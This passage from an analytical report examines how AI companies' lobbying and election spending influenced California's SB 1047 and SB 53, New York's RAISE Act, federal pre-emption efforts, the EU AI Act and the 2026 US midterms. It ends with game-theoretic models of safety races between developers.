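Meta remained the biggest spender in the other quarters of 2026. It reported spending $7.1 million from January to March, compared with Amazon's $4.4 million (Axios, *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter*, 2026), and $5.9 million from July to September (Gold, *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*, 2026). Lobbying firms earned almost $130 million from AI-related work for all their clients in 2025 (Bloomberg Government, *AI Companies Spend Record Amount on Lobbying*, 2026).

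Different compilers get different totals from the same disclosures. Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) gives $3.57 million for Google, while Issue One gives $5.3 million for Alphabet in the same quarter. *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*, from the government watchdog group POGO, puts combined spending by OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia at $7.5 million for July to September 2026, up 23 per cent on the previous quarter. That implies about $6.1 million for April to June, against $4.4 million in the table. Spending clearly grew on any count, but small differences between companies are not reliable.

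A filing also gives one total for all subjects. For the first quarter of 2026, Anthropic (2026) reported $1.56 million and listed topics including export controls, health care, Pentagon procurement and "Acceptable Use Policy". The company said its lobbyists had contacted the House, the Senate and the White House Office. It did not list the Pentagon, although Dario Amodei spent much of the quarter negotiating with Emil Michael, a Pentagon official. Amodei is not among the seven lobbyists listed, so the lobbying data contain almost no record of these negotiations, the company's most consequential that quarter.

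Lobbying spending can also rise because a company is in trouble. Anthropic's spending reached a record in April to June 2026, the quarter in which the Commerce Department imposed export controls on it. Axios reports that the company's models became unavailable as a result. Federal totals also omit lobbying of state governments, which passed the first American laws on the safety of the most advanced models.

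### SB 1047: amended, then vetoed

California state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The bill aimed to prevent AI from causing mass deaths or cyberattacks with damage above $500 million. It imposed duties only on developers that spent very large sums on computing power, a point Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* stresses in reply to critics who said the bill would crush start-ups. The main changes to the bill came in August 2024, shortly before the final vote.

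| Issue | Before the August amendments | After them |
|---|---|---|
| Standard of conduct | "Reasonable assurance" that a model is safe | "Reasonable care" to prevent disaster |
| Safety claims | Certified to the state under threat of perjury | Statements with less legal weight |
| Supervision | A new agency, the Frontier Model Division | A Board of Frontier Models, and the state's existing operations agency |
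| Enforcement before any harm | Broad | Narrow |
| People who adapt an open model | Could count as its developer | Exempt if they spend less than $10 million |

The bill kept its requirements for a written safety protocol, outside audits and protection for whistleblowers.

Anthropic had sent the legislature a "support if amended" letter in July. According to Campus Technology's *Anthropic Announces Cautious Support for New California AI Regulation Legislation* (2024), the company objected to letting the state enforce the law before any harm occurred and to the prescriptive guidance it expected from the new agency. The amendments removed the agency and cut back early enforcement. Zeff's *California weakens bill to prevent AI disasters before final vote* (2024) reports that Wiener said he had accepted "a number of very reasonable amendments" and addressed the core concerns of Anthropic and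 others. On 21 August, Anthropic (2024) told Governor Gavin Newsom that the new text was about halfway between its own version and the original, and that the benefits now "likely outweigh" the costs.

This is clear evidence of influence. The request was specific and came first, and the bill's author credited it. But it is poor evidence that money produced the influence. Anthropic reported spending $220,000 on federal lobbying that quarter, a small fraction of what Meta spent, and Meta wanted the bill dropped. Anthropic offered Wiener something he needed more, the conditional support of a company the bill would regulate.

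Other people also asked for changes. Calvin's *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* credits conversations with industry, academics and open-source developers. Calvin worked for one of the groups behind the bill and had reason to present the bargaining as constructive, but the exemption for adapted models supports this account. It greatly helped small companies that build on other people's models and did little for Anthropic, whose models are not open.

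Several of the amendments also fixed defects. Nobody can yet prove that an advanced model is safe, so requiring developers to certify safety under threat of perjury would have punished them for honest uncertainty. "Reasonable care" is the ordinary standard in American negligence law, which judges know how to apply. The cut in early enforcement is harder to defend on those grounds. If a state must generally wait for damage before it acts, it can only deter careless developers, and a single disaster could cost far more than the developer could pay.

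OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill in their own letters. OpenAI wrote to Wiener in August that the federal government should handle such risks and that the bill could drive engineers and companies out of California. Elon Musk, who owns xAI, backed the bill.

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. He argued that a law based on a model's size and cost would give the public a false sense of security, because smaller models could be just as dangerous. Taken at face value, this argument supports a broader law, which the bill's opponents did not want. He may also have chosen the objection that was easiest to defend. The opponents got the veto they had lobbied for, but no public document shows how much of the decision was due to their influence and how much to his own judgement.

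### SB 53: disclosure in place of liability

Wiener's next attempt, SB 53, began in January 2025 as a much smaller bill. It protected whistleblowers at AI companies and planned a public computing cluster, CalCompute, but did not regulate developers' safety practices. In June, an expert group that Newsom had convened after the veto published a report that emphasised transparency. Wiener rewrote the bill along those lines in July, as MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* describes.

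Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto. As Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) sets out, the most advanced developers must now:

- publish a safety framework and transparency reports;
- share their assessments of catastrophic risk with the state;
- report critical safety incidents;
- respect stronger protections for whistleblowers.

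SB 53 places its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. It leaves out SB 1047's liability for failing to take reasonable care. Wiener included a requirement for outside audits in July but dropped it in September.

Anthropic endorsed the bill on 8 September, three days after the last amendments. OpenAI had written to Newsom in August asking California to treat a developer as compliant if it had signed the EU's code of practice or agreed to federal testing. The final law contains a much narrower provision, which lets the state accept compliance with equivalent federal rules on incident reports. Meta called the law a positive step after Newsom signed it. TechNet, a trade association whose members include Google and Meta, opposed the bill.

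Developers plainly preferred a bill without audits, but nobody involved has credited a particular company with getting them removed, and Wiener also had to satisfy a governor who had vetoed his previous bill. The removal therefore counts as a change that companies liked, not one they are known to have caused. The bill met OpenAI's request in part at most, and a legislator who wanted to avoid duplicate paperwork could have thought of the same clause.

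The best-documented influence on SB 53 came from its supporters. An official analysis by the California Legislature lists the advocacy groups Economic Security California Action, Encode and the Secure AI Project as the bill's "source", the term used in Sacramento for sponsors. Sponsors usually help write a bill and gather support for it. If a trade association had played the same role in a bill to loosen safety rules, critics would call it capture, and Carpenter and Moss's test applies to both cases.

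SB 53 also resembles the strategy Wei and colleagues report of making large companies' existing practices compulsory. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google published safety frameworks before the law required them. But the law does little to keep smaller rivals out of the market, because most of them fall below its revenue threshold. Its main effect on the large developers is to stop them from quietly abandoning their frameworks.

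### The RAISE Act: rewritten at the governor's desk

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. Its sponsors were Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assembly Member Alex Bores. A super PAC backed by Greg Brockman later opposed Bores's run for Congress. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill on 19 December on condition that legislators amend it, according to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). Gounardes introduced the amending bill in January. The state Senate passed it by 58 votes to 1, according to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments*, and Hochul signed it on 27 March 2026.

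| Issue | As passed in June 2025 | As amended in March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Developers with the main duties | Those that spent more than $100 million on computing for training | Those with more than $500 million in revenue |
| Dangerous models | No release if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | No such ban; developers publish a framework and follow it |
| Safety incidents | Report within 72 hours | Report within 72 hours |
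| Maximum fine | $10 million, then $30 million for repeat violations | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Oversight | Existing state offices | A new office in the financial regulator |

The most important change from the June text is the loss of the ban, which would have let New York act against a developer for releasing a model it knew to be unreasonably dangerous. Under the amended law, a developer that publishes a weak framework and follows it may have complied. The maximum fine for a repeat violation also fell, from 6 per cent of annual revenue to 0.6 per cent for the smallest company that the law fully covers.

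In *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*, Andrews attributes the changes to a conflict between pressure from the technology industry and the sponsors' wish for stronger rules. City & State (2025) describes Hochul's first proposal as a complete rewrite and reports that, after a stalemate, legislative leaders won back some of the bill's strength. In June, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark had publicly expressed concern that the bill could burden smaller companies. In December, both Anthropic and OpenAI welcomed the law but called for a national one.

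Industry pressure on Hochul is well documented and probably contributed to the rewrite. But no public letter links a specific clause to a specific developer the way Anthropic's letter does for SB 1047. Hochul also had a legitimate reason for the rewrite. Most of the new text comes from California's law, and Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* notes that matching rules may make compliance easier for developers operating in both states.

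Because New York copied from California's law, companies did not have to win every concession twice. Wiener had given up audits and liability to get a law past Newsom, and his text then became the obvious compromise for New York's governor. A developer that spent money only in Sacramento could have benefited in Albany as well.

The revenue test does not obviously favour the companies with the most lobbyists. The June text would have covered a new laboratory that had raised $2 billion, spent $500 million on training and sold nothing, but the amended law would exempt it from the main duties. Both versions cover OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The exemption leaves a safety gap, because a model's danger does not depend on its developer's sales.

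### Pre-emption: a 99–1 defeat and what followed

In May 2025, before either state's law existed, the US House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. According to Minkin's *As Washington Debates Major Tech and AI Policy Changes*, the largest technology companies backed this moratorium heavily, and eight of them spent $36 million on lobbying in the first half of the year. That sum covers lobbying on every subject, including TikTok's effort to keep operating in the US. Anthropic opposed the moratorium, and Amodei called it too blunt in a New York Times essay. Anthropic spent $910,000 on lobbying in the second quarter, partly on the budget bill's AI provisions, according to Axios' *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying spending* (2025).

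On 1 July the Senate voted 99–1 to strike the moratorium. The margin overstates the opposition. Senator Ted Cruz, the moratorium's chief advocate, had agreed on a five-year version with Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, but she abandoned that compromise the day before the vote. Once it was clear that the moratorium would lose, its supporters had nothing to gain by voting to keep it, and Cruz voted to remove it.

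Several things explain the defeat better than a lack of money. The moratorium put no federal rules in place of the state laws, so opponents could point to protections that people would lose, such as child safety laws and a Tennessee law against copying musicians' voices. The laws' defenders were also unusually well placed. Forty state attorneys general from both parties and 17 Republican governors objected, and a governor can reach a senator of the same party without making a donation.

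The narrow Senate margin helped them. The budget bill passed only on the vice president's tie-breaking vote, so Republican leaders could not lose even one more senator over a side issue, and a handful of doubters had enormous bargaining power. Peltzman's model and the research on contributions also suggest that a recorded vote on a subject voters could understand was close to the worst setting for buying policy.

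Supporters then tried less visible routes. *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025) reports that Republican lawmakers circulated similar language again in November. They again failed to enact it. On 11 December President Trump signed an executive order that set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money. Issue One describes the order as a moratorium and counts it among the technology sector's biggest lobbying wins. But a president cannot repeal a state law by order, and Hochul signed the RAISE Act eight days later.

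The order suited the companies that had asked for pre-emption, and access probably matters more for an executive order than for a statute. Issue One points out that David Sacks, an adviser who it says had a leading role in the task force, still held stakes in hundreds of AI-related businesses through his investment firm. That conflict of interest is a reason to look further, but the public evidence does not show that lobbying produced the order, because Trump had opposed AI regulation since his first week back in office.

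| Proposal | Effect on state laws | Federal duties offered in exchange |
|---|---|---|
| House budget bill, May 2025 | Ten-year halt to enforcing most AI laws | None |
| Executive order, December 2025 | Lawsuits and threats to funding | None |
| House draft, June 2026 | Three-year freeze on laws about AI development | Audits of leading developers twice a year |
| Senate draft, September 2026 | Overrides state AI laws | A duty of care and a federal power to block unsafe models |

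Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, wrote the June draft (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). It would require audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind (Tech Times, *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years*, 2026) and write existing federal AI programmes into law (Kelley, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*, 2026). A safety group complained that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, and House Democrats rejected it within hours. The Senate draft goes further in both directions (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026).

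Each draft law proposed stricter federal duties than the one before, while OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia multiplied their lobbying budgets. This suggests that lobbying money alone did not shape the texts. The 99–1 vote had shown that Congress would not override state laws without something in return. Lobbyists may also have wanted some of the stricter duties, since Anthropic lists AI safety standards among its lobbying subjects. But the audit duty applies only to four named developers, so it cannot keep small rivals out of the market.

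The companies' central demand is still a single national framework in place of state rules. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) describes how the industry's main super PACs want this too.

### The European Union without American campaign money

Corporate election money plays a much smaller part in European politics. The European Commission, which drafts EU laws, does not stand for election, and some member states, including France, ban company donations to parties. But the technology industry does lobby EU institutions, spending €151 million a year according to a 2025 estimate by Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, which campaign against corporate influence. Researchers can therefore use Europe to study whether rules soften without large corporate campaign contributions, but not whether they soften without any corporate political spending.

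The EU dispute centred on general-purpose models, which can do many tasks and which other companies build into their products. The Commission's original proposal for the AI Act, in 2021, set no specific duties for them. In 2022, while governments and the European Parliament were considering how to add such duties, OpenAI told EU officials that its general-purpose systems should not count as inherently "high-risk", a category with heavy obligations. TIME magazine, which obtained documents on the lobbying, noted that the text Parliament approved in June 2023 left out earlier wording that treated general-purpose systems as inherently high-risk.

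Parliament's text matched OpenAI's request, but there is also a good argument for the change on its merits. The same model can write a poem or screen job applicants, and only the second use is high-risk. Parliament also gave developers of such models a separate set of duties.

Those duties nearly disappeared that November, when France, Germany and Italy proposed to replace them with codes of conduct that companies would write for themselves. The French developer Mistral and its German counterpart Aleph Alpha had both lobbied against regulating the models. Cédric O, an adviser to Mistral, had access because he had been France's digital minister until 2022. The governments also had their own economic motive, because they feared that strict rules would leave Europe dependent on American companies.

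The campaign got part of what it wanted. Under the final Act, every provider of a general-purpose model must document it and have a copyright policy, with some exemptions for open models. The duties to test for serious risks, reduce them and report incidents apply only to the most powerful models, which the Act presumes to be those trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. This is the strongest case for influence among the European episodes, since three governments adopted a position that their national developers had pressed on them. That influence was limited, because binding duties survived the opposition of the EU's three largest economies.

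A code of practice then had to spell out how developers could comply. Independent experts wrote it. They published drafts in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025, and the final text in July 2025. Nearly a thousand participants could comment. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl complained that the large developers had dedicated workshops with the experts while civil society groups had far less chance to speak. The March draft moved large-scale illegal discrimination from the list of risks that every signatory must assess to an optional list, which developers had reason to welcome.

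Unequal access is well documented here, but there was also an ordinary reason to meet developers separately, since only they could explain how a testing procedure would work inside their companies. There are also signs that the process was not captured. The final code still requires the largest developers to assess the risks of biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control over a model. Meta refused to sign it and said it went beyond the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, and xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security.

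In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European businesses, including Airbus and Mercedes-Benz, called for a two-year pause in the EU AI Act's main duties. The European Commission refused at first, but in November it proposed to postpone the rules for high-risk systems from August 2026 to as late as December 2027, or August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

Officials justified the delay by saying that the technical standards companies needed in order to comply were not ready, which was true. The delay therefore fixed a real defect, even though it also gave business much of what it had requested. Worry about Europe's competitiveness and pressure from the Trump administration also encouraged the delay. These reasons could explain it without any campaign contributions. The proposal did not postpone the duties on general-purpose models, which had applied since August 2025 and are the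 rules that most directly bind OpenAI, Google and Meta. Most of the relief went to the banks, hospitals and manufacturers that build or use high-risk systems.

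## AI money in the 2026 US elections

Lobbyists in Brussels mostly have to persuade whoever already holds office, while donors in the United States can also pay for campaigns to change who holds it. Two rival groups of AI donors did so before the November 2026 midterm elections. Super PACs focused on AI spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats, according to *A crypto and AI money guide to election night* (White, 2026). The donors hoped to win some of those seats and to influence politicians on whom they spent nothing.

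### The Fairshake model

The AI groups took their strategy from Fairshake, a super PAC funded by cryptocurrency companies. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) describes the method as building a huge fund, using it to punish candidates who oppose the industry's preferred rules, and giving to allies or possible allies in both parties. In 2024, crypto super PACs spent about $130 million on federal elections, including about $40 million on the Ohio Senate race. The Democrat Sherrod Brown lost his seat in that race, and Fairshake claimed credit.

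Other legislators could learn from Brown's defeat without Fairshake spending anything against them. This resembles Chamon and Kaplan's theory that most of a group's influence comes from threats it never has to carry out. An occasional expensive campaign keeps the threat believable.

CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they're spending on elections* (2026) presents the crypto industry's model of election spending as a success because Congress later passed a major law on stablecoins, crypto tokens tied to the value of a currency. But Trump, who signed the law, had courted the industry, and Ohio voted for him by a wide margin in the same election that Brown lost. In 2026, crypto super PACs also spent about $1 million on each of three House Democrats in safe or likely seats who had already voted for the industry's two main bills. That spending could have influenced those votes only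 if the members expected it.

### Two networks

The super PAC Leading the Future launched in August 2025 with about $100 million. It wants light regulation and a single national framework that overrides state laws. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, whose venture capital firm has invested in OpenAI, gave $25 million each, according to Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs lost their biggest general election bet of the midterms*. Other large donors include Greg Brockman, who also gave to MAGA Inc., and his wife Anna. OpenAI says it gives nothing to super PACs.

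Leading the Future is a super PAC, so it must name its donors. In the second quarter of 2026 it gave $10 million each to two other super PACs, Think Big, which supports Democrats, and American Mission, which supports Republicans, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026). Its spending is harder to trace. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) reports that The Intercept found the network had routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, which a watchdog says breaks the disclosure rules.

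The rival network, Public First, wants stronger safeguards. Two former members of Congress lead it, the Democrat Brad Carson and the Republican Chris Stewart. Its central organisation, Public First Action, is a 501(c)(4) nonprofit that does not disclose its donors. It works with a bipartisan super PAC, one for Democrats (Jobs and Democracy) and one for Republicans (Defending Our Values). By the end of June the group had raised more than $80 million, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026).

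Anthropic gave the nonprofit $20 million in February and another $20 million in July. Anthropic (2026) states that neither gift may be used to influence the election of any candidate. Many observers had assumed the money could be used that way until April, when the company confirmed the restriction to the publication Transformer (*Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections*).

The condition on Anthropic's gift to Public First probably matters less than it seems, because money is interchangeable. Suppose a group has $40 million from other donors and plans to spend half on public education and half on elections. If it then receives $20 million that it cannot spend on elections, it can use that for the education and spend all $40 million on elections. Outsiders cannot tell whether Public First did this. By June it had raised about $60 million from donors other than Anthropic,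 and in the second quarter it passed nearly $10 million to Jobs and Democracy. The condition also had a legal use, because federal contractors are banned from political giving. The ban does not cover Dario Amodei's own money, and he gave $1 million of it to Public First's bipartisan super PAC.

The two networks disagree less about policy than their advertisements suggest. Leading the Future told CNBC that it supports New York's RAISE Act in its final, weaker form. Carson said he would accept pre-emption as part of a comprehensive federal law. *AI super PACs flood money into state elections* (Jenkins, 2026) reports that both networks backed Byron Donalds for governor of Florida.

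Published totals for AI money range from $79 million to more than $200 million because they measure different things. The two networks say they had together raised more than $200 million by July. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) counts over $180 million in gifts from AI companies, executives and investors. White's $79 million covers only super PAC spending for or against federal candidates, so it leaves out state elections, where Meta's super PACs were prepared to spend $65 million.

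### New York's 12th District

The two networks fought hardest over a safely Democratic seat in Manhattan. Alex Bores, a co-author of the RAISE Act, entered the Democratic primary in October 2025, and Leading the Future set out to defeat him. It argued in an early advertisement that laws like his would create a "chaotic patchwork" of state rules, according to WYSU's *AI and tech are trying to influence the midterm elections* (2026). Public First spent heavily to support him.

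Reports of the cost differ partly because the spending grew so quickly. In mid-February, Public First's Democratic arm was spending $450,000 to support Bores, and Leading the Future had spent $1.1 million against him, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic-Backed Group Jumps Into New York Congressional Race* (2026). An undated snapshot of Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* shows $5.5 million for him and $4.2 million against. By 10 June, the super PAC Jobs and Democracy had reported spending $3.9 million on the race, according to its filing in the FEC's *24/48 Hour Report of Independent Expenditures* (2026). Its final total was $13 million, so about 70 per cent of its spending came in the last two weeks before the vote on 23 June.

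The final totals also differ in which groups they include. The count in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026) is the most relevant to AI money because it covers the AI super PACs on both sides and leaves out other technology donors.

| Source | Groups counted | For Bores | Against Bores | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sledge | The two networks only | Not separated | Not separated | $21.3 million |
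| Stan | The two networks only | About $15 million | $8.1 million | About $23 million |
| Rogelberg | AI super PACs on both sides | $19 million | $8 million | $27 million |
| WYSU | All AI and technology groups | Not separated | Not separated | More than $29 million |

Sledge's total matches the sum of the $13 million that Jenkins reports for Jobs and Democracy and Leading the Future's $8 million. Stan's higher figure for Public First may include an allied super PAC. Much of the remaining gap comes from You Can Push Back, a super PAC that belongs to neither network. The crypto billionaire Chris Larsen launched it, and it spent $3.3 million on Bores.

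Bores lost to Micah Lasher, 35 per cent to 39.1 per cent, according to AInauten's *The $27 million AI proxy war over Alex Bores*. Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act in the state legislature and also campaigned on AI safety. After his victory he told both AI companies that he would not take his cues from them. Even if Leading the Future's $8 million decided the race, it replaced one supporter of AI safety rules with another, and the two would probably vote the same way on a testing duty.

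The spending makes more sense as a warning to other politicians. Adam Kovacevich, who runs a technology trade group, told Rogelberg that Leading the Future wanted to show that anyone who pushes AI regulation without the industry's input will become a target, while Public First wanted to show that it would protect those who do. Both networks fell short of these goals. Bores lost even though his supporters spent more than twice as much as his opponents, but he came close to winning a race he had entered as one of many candidates.

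Nobody knows how Bores would have done without the money. Nathan Calvin, of the advocacy group Encode, argues in Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) that Bores was polling in single digits until the attacks made him famous. Calvin's group campaigns for AI safety laws, so he has reason to present the attacks as a mistake. Bores also received far more help than criticism, so the supportive advertisements could explain his rise as easily as a backlash could. Polls do not settle the question, because the two sides gave Transformer polls with starkly different results in March, according to its *Both sides claim the lead in AI’s high-stakes midterm race*. Lasher had $10 million in support from the former mayor Michael Bloomberg.

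### The general election

The AI super PACs spent much less after the primaries. Sledge calculated in late October that only 5 per cent of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. The two networks had spent $50.7 million in the primaries, 42 per cent of it on Bores. Leading the Future then spent about $10 million in the general election, mostly on safe seats, and finished with just over $20 million left.

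It spent heavily on only one competitive race, for the Senate in South Carolina, where two of its super PACs spent $4.8 million on the Republican, Darline Graham. Other counts put the AI money behind her at $4.1 million and $4.5 million. Graham, whose opponent called her "Data Center Darline", lost to the Democrat, Annie Andrews. Most Republicans whom either network had backed in close races also lost, according to a Fortune tally that Stan cites. *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) is the main source for the race-by-race figures in the table.

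| Race | AI money | Result |
|---|---|---|
| South Carolina, Senate | Leading the Future: $4.8 million for Darline Graham (Republican) | Graham lost |
| North Carolina, 1st District | Leading the Future: $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout (Republican) in the primary; Guardrails Alliance, a pro-regulation super PAC: $612,000 against her in the general election | Buckhout lost |
| Alabama, 2nd District | Public First: $960,000 for Rhett Marques (Republican) in the primary | Marques lost |
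| Colorado, 8th District | Public First: $600,000 against Gabe Evans (Republican) | Evans lost |
| Nebraska, Senate | Public First: $263,000 for Pete Ricketts (Republican) in the primary | Ricketts won |

The donors may have retreated from contested races because their threats were working, in which case Chamon and Kaplan's theory predicts low spending, or because they expected their money to hurt the candidates it was supposed to help. The second explanation fits better. Sam Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working, and Rouhandeh (2026), in *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms*, cites a September poll in which more than 75 per cent of Americans expressed fears and concerns about the growth of AI.

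Democratic candidates had also begun to attack opponents for having the industry's support. Tech Oversight Project's *The AI Election* (2026) found Democratic advertisements about holding technology companies to account in 136 races for Congress and governor, compared with two such advertisements from 2020 to 2024. One of them attacked Buckhout for having the support of an AI super PAC. The project campaigns against the large technology companies and wants Democrats to keep using the message, but the increase is too large to attribute to its bias. However, most of the advertisements concerned data centres, the cost of living and corruption, and winning on those issues does not commit a candidate to any position on testing AI models.

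### Why win rates do not measure influence

After the election, Fairshake said it had backed the winner in 86 of 93 races, a success rate of 92 per cent. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, separated the races by how close they were. Fairshake's candidates won all 74 races in which they were clear or likely favourites, and 10 of the 18 that were competitive. The favourites made up 80 per cent of these 92 races, so the overall rate was

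0.80 × 100% + 0.20 × 56% ≈ 91%

A group could therefore reach a 91 per cent win rate even if it won barely more than half of its competitive races. It could raise the rate further by giving small sums to more incumbents who face no serious opponent. Counting dollars instead of races gives a much lower rate, because about half of the $154.5 million Fairshake spent went to the losing side.

The AI networks' win records are weak evidence that their spending decided races, because the networks backed candidates who were likely to win anyway. By July, 25 of the 28 candidates Leading the Future had supported had won their primaries, and two had yet to face theirs. Every candidate Public First had supported except Bores had won. The major networks did not back a single underdog, according to White's election guide, and many of their candidates were incumbents.

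Losses are no better a measure of the effect of AI money. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) describes an election in which Democrats won control of Congress and anger about data centres influenced important races. Republicans did badly whether or not they had AI money. Public First called the results "a crushing blow" to the industry's campaign against regulation, but Republicans it had supported, such as Rhett Marques in Alabama, also lost.

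What matters is the difference that the money made:

effect = P(win with the money) − P(win without it)

A super PAC's win rate does not measure how much its spending changed the vote. If $4 million in spending raises a Republican's 2026 vote share from 44 to 48 per cent, the race still counts as a failure because the candidate loses. An incumbent who would have won by 30 points without the spending, and wins by 30 with it, counts as a success. Only the close-election design or a similar comparison could separate the effect of the spending from the result the candidate would have had anyway, and its estimate would be very imprecise because there are so few AI races in a single cycle.

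### What would show that threats work

Even a good estimate of the effect on elections would miss the purpose of the Fairshake model, which is to change the behaviour of people who win. To detect that, researchers could compare legislators with a strong challenger, who have reason to fear a hostile campaign, with legislators who have safe seats or are retiring, before and after a group announces its budget. Let Y be the share of each group that sponsors or votes for AI safety bills. The effect of the threat is then

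(Y after − Y before, exposed legislators) − (Y after − Y before, safe legislators)

In an invented example, support among exposed legislators falls from 30 to 22 per cent after Leading the Future's launch, while support among safe legislators rises from 30 to 34 per cent. The estimated effect is the first change minus the second, or −8 − 4 = −12 points. Subtracting the second change removes the effect of anything that influences both groups equally, such as news about a dangerous new model.

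The comparison has its own confounder, because legislators in close seats also pay more attention to voters, who were turning against AI. That would push these legislators towards stricter rules and hide some of the threat's effect. Public First's promise of support would push them the same way, so the method would measure the combined effect of the two networks. Some legislators may also be too frightened to draft a bill at all, and records of votes and sponsors will not show this.

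Nobody appears to have published such a study of AI money yet, and the available evidence consists of individual cases. According to Axios, Doug Fiefia, a Republican in Utah, refused to drop an AI transparency bill when the White House pressed him, criticised AI super PACs in his campaign and won his race for the state Senate. Carson told CNBC in July that he had seen more AI bills in Congress, which suggests that intimidation was not working. But Carson leads one of the networks, and worry about more capable models could have produced the bills despite the threats. Neither account would include legislators who decided to stay quiet.

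The new Congress, which meets in January 2027, will provide better evidence. Before the election, Kovacevich predicted that a Democratic Congress would probably work on bipartisan AI regulation whatever the super PACs did. Paul Jorgensen, who researches campaign finance at the University of Texas Rio Grande Valley, told the Texas Tribune (2026) that the spending would certainly affect how members vote. Both could be right, because money may affect the details of a law that would pass anyway.

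That is most likely to happen with pre-emption. Steve Scalise, who led the House Republicans' legislative agenda in 2026, told CNBC that overriding state laws would be the foundation of anything his party did. Ted Lieu, a co-chair of the House Democrats' commission on AI, said that members of both parties opposed "preempting with nothing". Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so a federal law will probably have to combine some limits on state laws with federal duties. Researchers could then check whether members whom Leading the Future had supported or threatened accepted weaker duties than colleagues with similar voting records and districts.

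## Political spending and the race between AI developers

A developer that keeps a safety norm usually loses some time, money or customers by doing so. Rivals that do not follow the norm gain part of what that developer loses, and political spending could increase their advantage by winning officials over to the laxer side. Norms could then erode even if every developer would rather keep them, a process often called a race to the bottom.

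### A race in which safety costs speed

In *Racing to the Precipice* (technical report 2013, journal article 2016), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman modelled n teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (every precaution). The team with the highest score, c − s, wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

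A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 after a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI succeeds, where e stands for enmity. At e = 1, a team dislikes a rival's success as much as a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. If a team cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e. But the team would have won one time in n anyway, and in those cases its AI is now riskier, which costs it ε/n. Gain and cost balance when

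s = µ / (en)

or at full safety if µ is at least en. With two teams, µ = 1 and e = 1, each team stops at s = 0.5, and the race ends in disaster half the time. The table applies the model's formulas to other cases, all with µ = 1.

| Teams | Enmity (e) | Risk if nobody knows any team's capability | Risk if each team knows only its own | Risk if every team knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
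| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

More teams and more enmity between them raise the risk in all of these cases. Knowledge of the teams' capabilities also raises it, which surprised Armstrong and colleagues. A team that knows it is weak can win only by taking risks. When capabilities are public, the leading team sets its safety level at its lead over the runner-up divided by the enmity (e), so it takes fewer precautions when a rival is close behind.

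The model does not include a government, but its assumptions also show what a rule would be worth to the teams. Without a rule, two teams with µ = 1 and e = 1 that do not know their capabilities would each have an expected payoff of 0.25. If a law required full safety from both, each would still win half the time, disasters would stop, and the expected payoff would double to 0.50. Both teams should therefore be willing to pay for the law. But a team that obtained an exemption could raise its expected payoff to 0.54 by cutting its safety to 0.82 and winning two races in three, while its rival's payoff would fall to 0.33.

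Real developers probably have less reason to want such a law than the teams in the model do. In the model, the winner loses its whole payoff if a disaster happens, while a real company bears only part of the harm its product does to others.

### A contest over the rules

Developers also compete for customers, and a customer may dislike the norm. The following example is the author's own and comes from no published study. Two firms compete for a $200 million contract, and each one's chance of winning equals its share of their total political spending. If a firm spends x and its rival spends y, both in millions of dollars, the firm's expected profit is

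200 × x / (x + y) − x

Each firm raises its spending until another dollar adds only one dollar to its expected winnings. That happens when both spend $50 million. Each then wins half the time and nets $50 million on average, which is $100 million in expected winnings minus $50 million in spending.

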